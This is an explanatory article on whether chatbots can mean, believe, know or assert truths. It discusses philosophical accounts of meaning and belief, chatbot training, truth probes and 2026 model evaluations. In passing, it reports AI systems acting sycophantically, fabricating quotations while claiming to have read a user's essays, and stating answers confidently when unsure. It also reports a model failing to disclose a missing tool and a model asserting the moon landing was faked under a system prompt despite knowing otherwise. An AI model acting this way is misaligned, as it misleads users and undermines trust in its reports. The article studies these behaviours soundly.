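# Whether AI systems can know or assert truth, and how machine answers differ from truths settled by public debate

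## What it takes to say something true, to know it and to assert it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer people. Many people now ask chatbots factual questions that they would once have looked up in a reference book or asked a colleague. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can mean, believe, know or assert anything, and these are separate questions that are easily confused.

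Suppose a user asks Claude, "What is the capital of Spain?" and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026) begin *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* with this exchange, which they take from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. They ask whether the sentence expresses a truth, and set aside as more difficult whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. We can ask separately whether the sentence is true, whether Claude believes it, whether Claude knows it, whether Claude has asserted it, and whether the user can learn from the answer that Madrid is the capital.

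When a geography teacher tells a pupil the same thing, the answer to all five questions is yes, so nobody asks them separately. The sentence is true, and the teacher believes it. The teacher also knows it, which takes more than being right. Someone who chose Madrid by tossing a coin would be right without knowing, though philosophers disagree about what that person lacks. The teacher has also asserted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, asserting is the act of claiming that something is the case, and a person who makes such a claim is answerable for it. Finally, the pupil now knows something new.

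### Cases in which the answers differ

A parrot can be trained to squawk "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Written down, the sounds form a true English sentence. But as far as anyone can tell, the bird has no view about Spain, and nobody would blame it if the capital changed and the sentence became false. It may not even have produced a sentence. The philosopher David Kaplan, whose view Stone and Stojnić discuss, thinks a sound is a particular word because the speaker intends to repeat that word. A visitor could still learn the capital from the parrot, given some reason to think its owner teaches it only correct sentences. Chatbots have been compared to parrots since at least 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots".

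A thermometer on a wall in Madrid reads 31 degrees. It produces no sentence, yet the reading is right or wrong, and anyone who looks at it can learn the temperature. Few people would say that the thermometer believes or claims that it is hot. The people who marked the scale gave the reading its content. The philosopher John Searle wrote more generally that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and Stone and Stojnić apply this point to railway station signs that display automatic summaries of how the trains are running.

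A printed encyclopedia contains the same sentence about Madrid, and readers can learn from it although the book has no beliefs. The author or publisher has asserted the sentence and will issue a correction if it turns out to be wrong. That backing can later lapse. A 1970 edition that gives Bonn as the capital of West Germany still presents the claim as true, but its publisher no longer stands behind it as a description of Germany today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of an obsolete label on a bottle.

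A speaker can assert something without believing it. When a geographer who knows that the capital of Spain is Madrid tells a tourist that it is Barcelona, the geographer has still made an assertion, though it is false and the geographer does not believe it. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, compared a lie to a promise that the speaker does not intend to keep. In both cases, the speaker abuses the act but still performs it. A liar can also say something true by mistake. If the geographer wrongly thinks that the capital is Barcelona and says "Madrid" to mislead the tourist, the sentence is true, but the geographer neither believes it nor knows it. It is less clear whether the tourist has learned anything or has only picked up a true belief by luck.

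The parrot, the encyclopedia, the bungling liar and the honest teacher all produce the same words, so the wording of a chatbot's answer alone cannot show which of the five things has happened.

### Propositions and truth

The teacher's sentence expresses a proposition, which the pupil comes to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) defines propositions as the shareable objects of belief and similar attitudes, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España" express the same proposition. The same words can also express different propositions on different occasions. If Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid each think "it is raining", and it is raining only in London, then Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they believe different propositions. Time matters as well as place. In 1603, when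 the Spanish court sat at Valladolid, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would have expressed a falsehood.

Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it can be true or false. The chatbot's answer looks truth-apt, and the user's question is not. But a speaker can utter a truth-apt sentence without claiming that it is true. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt or wish for the same proposition, or put it as a question. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, likewise distinguished utterances that put a content forward as true from those that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his distinction with the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street". Someone who says this utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. In the same way, a chatbot that outputs "If Madrid is the capital of Spain,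 the embassy will be there" expresses the proposition about Madrid without putting it forward as true.

Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist. Two sentences with the same meaning have something in common, they say, but so do two red things, and it does not follow that there is a third object to which both are related. Their doubt is only about what exists, so they can still accept that two people can say the same thing in different words.

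On the traditional account of truth, the correspondence theory, a proposition is true if it matches how things are. Aristotle defined truth in part as saying "of what is that it is". Bertrand Russell, in 1912, held that a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces an older version to Plato. On that version, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true if the city that "Madrid" picks out has the property that the rest of the sentence ascribes to it. Plato needed this to answer the argument that false judgment is impossible because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and so to judge nothing. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is false, but it is about a real city and a real property that belongs to another city. The older version has trouble with sentences of a different form,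 such as "If Madrid is the capital, Barcelona is not", but Russell's version avoids that limit by appealing to whole facts.

Deflationists think that the search for the nature of truth is a mistake. They start from what they call the equivalence schema:

*The proposition that p is true if, and only if, p.*

With the chatbot's answer in place of *p*, the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain is true if, and only if, Madrid is the capital of Spain. Correspondence theorists also accept this but think that something about the nature of truth explains it, while deflationists think there is nothing left to explain. Frege, whom deflationists often count as a forerunner, remarked that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". On this view, a user who reads the answer about Madrid and says "That's true" has said only that Madrid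 is the capital of Spain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), last revised in June 2026, argues for this with an example similar to the Madrid sentence. Venezuela's political history explains why it is true that Caracas is its capital, while the physics of the solar system explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun. These explanations are unrelated, so the two truths seem to share no underlying nature. Truths are like games in this respect. Chess and catch are both games, but no single explanation covers both, whereas common descent explains why all mammals are mammals. Deflationists still think the word "true" is useful, because it lets people generalise. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely cannot list every sentence it will ever produce, but can say "Everything it tells me is true."

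The Madrid answer has the same truth value on both accounts, and that value depends on Spain, not on what the speaker believes or how honest or well informed the speaker is. That is why the bungling liar can say something true. Consensus theories do make truth depend on people, because they tie it to what inquirers would agree on under suitable conditions.

### How a chatbot produces its answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages and reward different things at each stage. The first stage, called pretraining, needs an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, material from partner organisations, and text that earlier OpenAI models generated.

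During pretraining the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. According to *RLP* (2025), this is still the standard way to pretrain a language model. With invented figures, and whole words in place of tokens, the probabilities might look like this:

| Next word | After "The capital of Spain is" | After "The boy got it wrong. He wrote that the capital of Spain is" |
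|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Barcelona | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| all other words | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Training then compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) states the objective formally. For a passage of words x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the model's parameters should make this sum as large as possible:

log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

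Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the passage in the middle column continues with "Madrid", the term is log 0.90, or about −0.11. If it continues with "Barcelona", the term is log 0.01, or about −4.6, and training will raise the probability of "Barcelona".

So pretraining rewards the model for matching the text. Most writers who mention the capital of Spain get it right, so for this question matching the text is nearly the same as getting the facts right. The two differ in the right-hand column, where the best prediction is a false answer. They also differ wherever many writers share a mistake, and Stone and Stojnić point out that the internet is full of misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some newer methods borrow techniques from later stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), for example, the model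 predicts a stretch of text and receives a reward based on how its prediction compares with the original, so the standard is still what somebody wrote.

To produce an answer, the system picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained may well continue "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is the capital of Portugal?" instead of answering, because quizzes list questions one after another.

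After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it, or train it further, to answer questions. In one common form of fine-tuning, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who make such choices. This process rewards answers that raters tend to like. A rater who knows the capital of Spain will like the true answer, but on less familiar topics, raters may prefer an answer that sounds confident or agrees with the person asking. Stone and Stojnić connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Spain and adds "I think it's Barcelona", a sycophantic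 system agrees. Stone and Stojnić cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots often give up a correct answer when a user challenges it.

Another form of fine-tuning uses questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's response with a reference answer, and the model earns a reward if the two agree. For the Madrid question, "Madrid" might earn 1 and anything else 0. This method comes closer to rewarding truth than the others do, but it rewards agreement with the reference answer even when that answer is wrong. A lucky guess also earns as much as a well-founded answer, and if "I don't know" earns 0, like a wrong answer, the model loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, to train its models to write out a long chain of reasoning before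 they reply.

The chatbots people use add more to the model. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, comes before the user's question. Many chatbots can also search the web or run other tools, and the results become part of the model's input. A Spanish government page in the input makes "Madrid" even more likely, while a page of falsehoods can make it less likely. Answering does not normally change the model's parameters, so a search earns no reward during the conversation, although developers can reward good tool use beforehand. Stone and Stojnić think these additions constrain what a chatbot produces, but the preferences from its training still determine the final wording.

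### Where systems stand in late 2026

Naming the capital of Spain is too easy to test current AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

Factual recall is patchier. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, without search on a benchmark covering 41 topics. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score by answering 70 of 100 questions correctly, getting 13 wrong and declining 17, or by answering 57 correctly and declining the rest. A user would have much better reason to rely on the second model. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor,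 Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Anthropic had found something similar in Claude Opus 5, which was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. In a surprising number of cases, Opus 5 also stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test used only conversations where a model had already been flagged for errors, the results don't measure the error rate in everyday use. In another test, OpenAI set a task that would normally need a web search and made the search tool unavailable. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did.

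A model sometimes gives a false answer even when it has the correct information. Anthropic tested whether a model under pressure will contradict the belief it states otherwise. When a system prompt steered Mythos 5.1 toward saying the moon landing was faked, it sometimes did so, even though its earlier reasoning had identified the claim as false.

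## Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything, and so can be true

A string of letters that means nothing is neither true nor false, so a chatbot's answer can be true only if it means something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the question with a contrast based on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work. Ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, but the ants haven't said anything, true or false.

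A chatbot's answer looks like Luke's message, but some philosophers think it has no more meaning than the trail. The dispute is about whether the words themselves have meaning, which is a separate question from whether the chatbot means anything by them.

### The argument that chatbot output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, side with the ants. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

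1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, such as an intention to refer to a particular thing.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, what language models produce has no literal meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that chatbots produce meaningful sentences has to reject one of them.

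Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires intentions, and they begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If that judgment is right, her word "bat" meant the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to think it meant the equipment, and her intention seems to have determined the meaning.

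Pronouns raise the same problem. Given the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see anything far away, it is natural to picture Sita wearing them. With a little more background, the second sentence could mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses. These are different propositions, and some could be true while others are false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a person says the sentences, the speaker's intention determines which proposition they express, but that nothing determines this when a language model outputs them, so there is no fact about which proposition the output expresses.

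Such cases cannot show that everything a chatbot produces is meaningless, because a sentence like "Madrid is the capital of Spain" contains no pronoun and no obvious ambiguity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages. They get their meaning from conventions, which differ between communities. In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention has to determine which variety of English she is speaking. On this view, even the Madrid sentence is English only if whoever produces it is in some way using English.

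A speaker cannot make a word mean something just by intending it. In Toronto, Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to think that her listeners will understand. The intentions need not be conscious. Children speak long before they have the concept of a convention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Sita has two concepts that she expresses with "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If the animal concept is part of the belief that leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

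Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this. A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers can also train the same type of network on protein structures or brain scans, and nothing in the network indicates whether its numbers stand for words or proteins. Finally, training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together. A model has no beliefs about trains and stations like those Sita draws on when she tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University.

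The claim about vectors is wrong for current models. As Stone and Stojnić explain, early systems gave each word a single fixed vector, but current language models compute a new one for each occurrence from the surrounding text. Training separates the vectors for "racket" when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" from those when it appears near "din" and "banging". They cite studies which found that models do separate word senses in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that two clusters of numbers, however distinct, are not by themselves about sport or noise.

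### Meaning without the right intention

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots may well lack the intentions in question but deny that meaning requires them. Their evidence comes from human speech. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "rats" instead of "cats". The contestant has said something false and loses the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. The word "rats" kept its ordinary meaning although the contestant never intended to use it. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about school but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

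Stone and Stojnić argue that the way people produce speech, rather than their intentions, makes a sound the word "rats". An idea activates several related entries in a speaker's mental vocabulary, and the most active one is selected, even if it is the wrong one. The speaker has then uttered that word, and its meaning comes from the conventions and history attached to it. This also explains why what Sita said about the bat in the window was false, since her mental vocabulary supplied the word for the animal. Chatbots also select items that they have learned from other people's usage, and Stone and Stojnić think that this is enough for them to produce meaningful words. They compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

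Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language also settle what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". It still sounds wrong to them after the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher, even though Bush worshipping Thatcher would make sense. If intentions fixed what pronouns refer to, the explanation should remove the oddity. According to Stone and Stojnić, "her" in a parallel sentence like this must refer to whoever held the same grammatical position in the first half, which here is Reagan.

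Other sentences allow more than one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if she is reacting to the tickling and Stanley if she is joining in. The rules determine whom "him" refers to once the structure is settled, but they don't determine which structure a chatbot's output has. The sentences about the red glasses may have the same problem. That would make some of a chatbot's output ambiguous, which is a much weaker result than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's.

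The slips are good evidence that a word can have its meaning without a specific intention to use that word. They are weaker evidence against requiring a general intention to speak the language, because the contestant who says "rats" still intends to speak English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could argue that meaning requires only this general intention. A chatbot would then need something else to connect its output to English.

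### The octopus and the problem of grounding

An older argument starts from the fact that language models have no contact with the things their words are supposed to be about. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take one person's place without the other noticing. But it cannot keep up when the conversation turns to a coconut catapult, which is the part of the story anotherpanacea singles out in *Denotation Without Answerability*. It also cannot help when a bear attacks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, because it cannot connect words with things. Philosophers call this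 connection grounding.

The story makes a good case that the octopus does not understand coconuts, but it does not show that the word "coconut" in its messages fails to refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen separate these two questions. Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn how words relate to things, but a word might relate to a thing without the system having learned how. The catapult example is also a poor guide to what a chatbot can do in practice, because the octopus has seen only one pair of correspondents' messages, while a language model learns from trillions of words, including many about catapults.

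Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered that a model can acquire meaning from the way words relate to one another. The idea works best for logical words. Someone who infers "A and B" from "A" and "B", and infers each of them from "A and B", seems to grasp the full meaning of "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a simple electronic circuit follows the same pattern with high and low voltages. Following the pattern amounts to using the word "and" only if the things joined already express propositions, which is the point in dispute.

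Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models bypass the grounding problem without solving it, by using text from people who have already connected words with the world through experience and shared practice. Many current chatbots also learn from images, which give them another source of information. This would not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who consider a picture inside the network to be only more numbers.

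### Words that refer through their history

The idea that words can bring their connections with them has a longer history in philosophy. Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one sentence that wrongly credited Peano, rather than Gödel, with the incompleteness proof. Luke's message that Peano produced the proof is about Peano, so it is false. It would be about Gödel, and true, if the name referred to whoever fitted Luke's information. The name refers to Peano because people once used it for him and others passed it on until it reached Luke. Externalism about reference is the view that facts outside a speaker's mind, such as this history, help determine what the speaker's words refer to.

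Putnam supported the view with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But their words referred to different liquids, because people on each planet used the word for the liquid found there. Speakers also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, so someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

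Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model learns from text whose words have histories that lead back to Peano, to water and to beeches. If a model belongs to the community that uses these words, its words refer too, even if it has no experience of what they refer to. They think a chatbot's ordinary-looking conversation is some reason to count it as a member, though they do not claim to have settled the matter.

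Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it makes intentions unnecessary. Saul Kripke, one of its founders, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain of uses that links the name to the emperor.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that this intention serves to make sure that a new user of a name carries on its old use. People can decide to name an aardvark Napoleon, so their intentions matter when they first learn a name. After that, they keep using it for the same person unless they decide otherwise. A language model needs no such intention, because its developers build it to continue the usage in its training text. Koch assumes throughout that models have no mental states.

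Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), doubts that models use words exactly as the people who wrote their training text did. Models learn from statistics, and a system without eyes cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that a model can continue people's use of a name by different means. This seems right for names, since Luke could refer to Peano without being able to recognise him.

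Green prefers an argument that does not depend on chains of names. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb, but not what they mean, his words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to form the same letters would not be words. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. His argument covers words such as "and" and "all", which nobody introduced by naming something.

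Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too. Someone who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" has not uttered the word. He also thinks that grammar alone cannot connect a name with a person. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody somewhere happens to have it, he has not referred to that person. Green could reply that a made-up name has no established meaning for the speaker to inherit. But then the word's history connects it to what it refers to, as Koch says.

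Cappelen and Dever go further and drop the requirement of intentions. In a 2021 book they proposed that a name used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing that name concerned a famous boxer, then on this proposal a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Green has a better answer for shared names. "Aristotle" can refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, and the rest of a sentence usually shows which. When it doesn't, the name is ambiguous, as it sometimes is when people use it.

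Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most probing objection is a thought experiment. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts contain exactly the same patterns of words. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, and would give the same outputs. Meaning therefore seems to play no part in what the model does. An externalist can answer that the two models are like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth, who were alike inside but referred to different liquids. The example shows that the parameters alone do not determine meaning, which externalists already believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a causal history is not enough, since most effects, such as footprints and rust, do not represent their causes. But a model's training text consists of words that already have meanings, and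 training makes the model keep using them as their writers did. Koch's account therefore gives a plausible substitute for the general intention to speak English, though it has not persuaded those who think that only a mind can follow a convention.

### What it means to call an answer wrong

If a chatbot outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", people say that it has made an error, which they could not say of a meaningless string. Stone and Stojnić give an example from 2025, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It replied that it had read every word, but Guinzburg had not written the lines it quoted from one of the essays. Calling the quotations fabricated treats the reply as a claim about her essay. In Stone and Stojnić's view, critics can say what a chatbot got wrong only if its sentences mean something.

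Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still call chatbot output false, in a qualified sense. Someone who finds an ant trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window" will automatically read it as if a competent speaker had written it, while knowing that nobody did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning this reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and think that people give it to chatbot output all the time. On their account, a chatbot's fabrications, or "hallucinations", are sentences that are false on their most natural reading. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, the user does best to take "bats" to mean the animals, because only that reading is relevant and informative.

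Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a user who thought of sports equipment would not have misunderstood the chatbot's answer, since there was nothing to understand. That is hard to believe, because most people would say that the user had misread it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the user misread the imaginary speaker, but the standard for a correct reading would then come from the conventions of English, which Stone and Stojnić say give the answer its meaning.

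Floridi and colleagues offer a definition of hallucination that does not depend on who wins this dispute. For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(*h*) be the propositions that a human reader takes from the model's output. The output is free of hallucination if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

that is, if everything the reader takes from it is also something that the sources support. The proposition that Barcelona is the capital of Spain fails this test. The definition measures support and not truth, so an unsupported guess counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be true, and a mistake that all the reliable sources share does not.

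Both sides can therefore check an answer about Madrid against the facts about Spain. Stone and Stojnić hold that the chatbot's sentence is itself true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye instead attribute the truth to the proposition the user reads into it, and they think people can gain knowledge this way even from meaningless output.

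## Whether a language model believes anything

A parrot can say something true without believing it, so a chatbot's sentences could be true even if the chatbot believes nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that language models lack the beliefs that give a speaker's words their meaning, while many users assume the opposite when they ask a chatbot what it thinks. Who is right depends on what a belief is, how models behave, and what goes on inside them.

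### Two accounts of belief

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) adds two distinctions that matter for machines. The first is that belief comes in degrees, called credences. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain. The second is between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds even when not thinking about it, as people still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. An occurrent belief is a judgment that someone is making right now. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's dispositional beliefs would lie in its weights, the parameters that training sets, and its occurrent beliefs in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

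On one account, a belief is an internal representation that guides behaviour. A driver who believes a bridge is closed has a brain state that represents the closure and makes the driver take another road. On this account, finding out whether a machine has beliefs requires looking inside it for states that represent things and guide its behaviour in the same way.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. It grew out of work by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked in 1973 how an interpreter could work out what someone believes and means from behaviour alone. An interpretationist would count the driver's detour as good evidence of the belief, whatever form the belief takes in the brain.

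The two accounts rarely disagree about people, but they do disagree about simple machines. A thermostat behaves as if it believes the room is at 60 degrees and wants it at 70. Chalmers thinks it plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, though perhaps no beliefs in the ordinary sense. An interpretationist who doesn't want to credit thermostats with beliefs has to require much richer behaviour than switching the heating on and off.

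Some critics think no experiment is needed to show that language models lack beliefs, because a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict text about Spain better if it represented which city is the capital.

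There is good evidence that models represent some things nobody told them to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

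### How a truth probe works

Li and colleagues read the board with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train separately from the language model. A truth probe works in the same way, but its target is whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They collect statements whose truth is beyond dispute. For a study of role-play, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true statements and 800 false ones.
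2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer of the network, usually at the last token of the statement.
3. They fit a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true.
4. They check the classifier on statements about other topics.
5. They apply it to the statements they are interested in.

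Suppose a model had only two activations, h₁ and h₂, instead of thousands. The fitted probe might compute a score s = 2h₁ − h₂ and convert it into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If "Madrid is the capital of Spain" produced the activations 1.5 and 0.5, the score would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92. If "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" produced −0.5 and 1, the score would be −2 and the probability 0.12. The probe receives only the activations, not the words. Researchers call the set of weights, here 2 and −1, a direction, because moving the activations along it raises the probability.

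### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour, such as offering bets, seem to fail. A person who can win a dollar by betting on either of two events will pick the one that seems more likely, but a language model cannot spend the dollar and may not want it.

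Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. If a model answers geography questions well, but a pattern of activity in it is equally strong for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", the pattern does not meet this standard because it cannot explain the model's correct answers.

Coherence means that the representation is logically consistent and stays the same when a statement is rephrased. Early truth probes did not meet this requirement. In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained probes without telling them which statements were true, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on statements labeled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their data had no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", and when Levinstein and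 Herrmann added negations, the accuracy of such probes on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Burns and colleagues' method also proved fragile. Both kinds of probe had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that even affirmative and negative statements about cities could have different truth directions. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that their error detectors generalised only between tasks that required similar skills. A model that fails this requirement might still track what is true, but in different ways for different subjects, so researchers would have no single representation to examine.

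The last requirement is that the model use the representation when it produces an answer. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers could find the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and shift them towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the representation fails the requirement. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind, altering the activations to see whether the model's true-or-false verdicts changed. Herrmann and Levinstein know of no comprehensive test of use, partly because a model could use the same belief to inform people or to deceive them.

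### What a truth probe cannot show

Researchers can train probes only on settled questions, and on those questions truth coincides with other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A probe that scores well may therefore have found a representation of what people agree on. Sturgeon and colleagues add that a probe might track how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can also learn the task from its training examples without revealing what the model's activations encode.

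Probes might reveal something that a model's answers do not. According to *Not One Belief*, earlier research found that a model may encode the correct answer while giving a wrong one.

Work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that probes usually add much. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that when models write their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. *Not One Belief* reports that in dialogues with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading changed to match whichever answer the model kept.

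None of this counts against belief as such, since what sincere people say usually matches what they believe too. But a probe that follows the model's answer adds little evidence beyond the answer itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that some false answers look much like true ones in a model's activations. This makes those errors harder to detect, but it doesn't count against belief either. We would expect the same of sincere mistakes, because people who believe a falsehood have no inner signal that it is false.

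### Implanting a false belief

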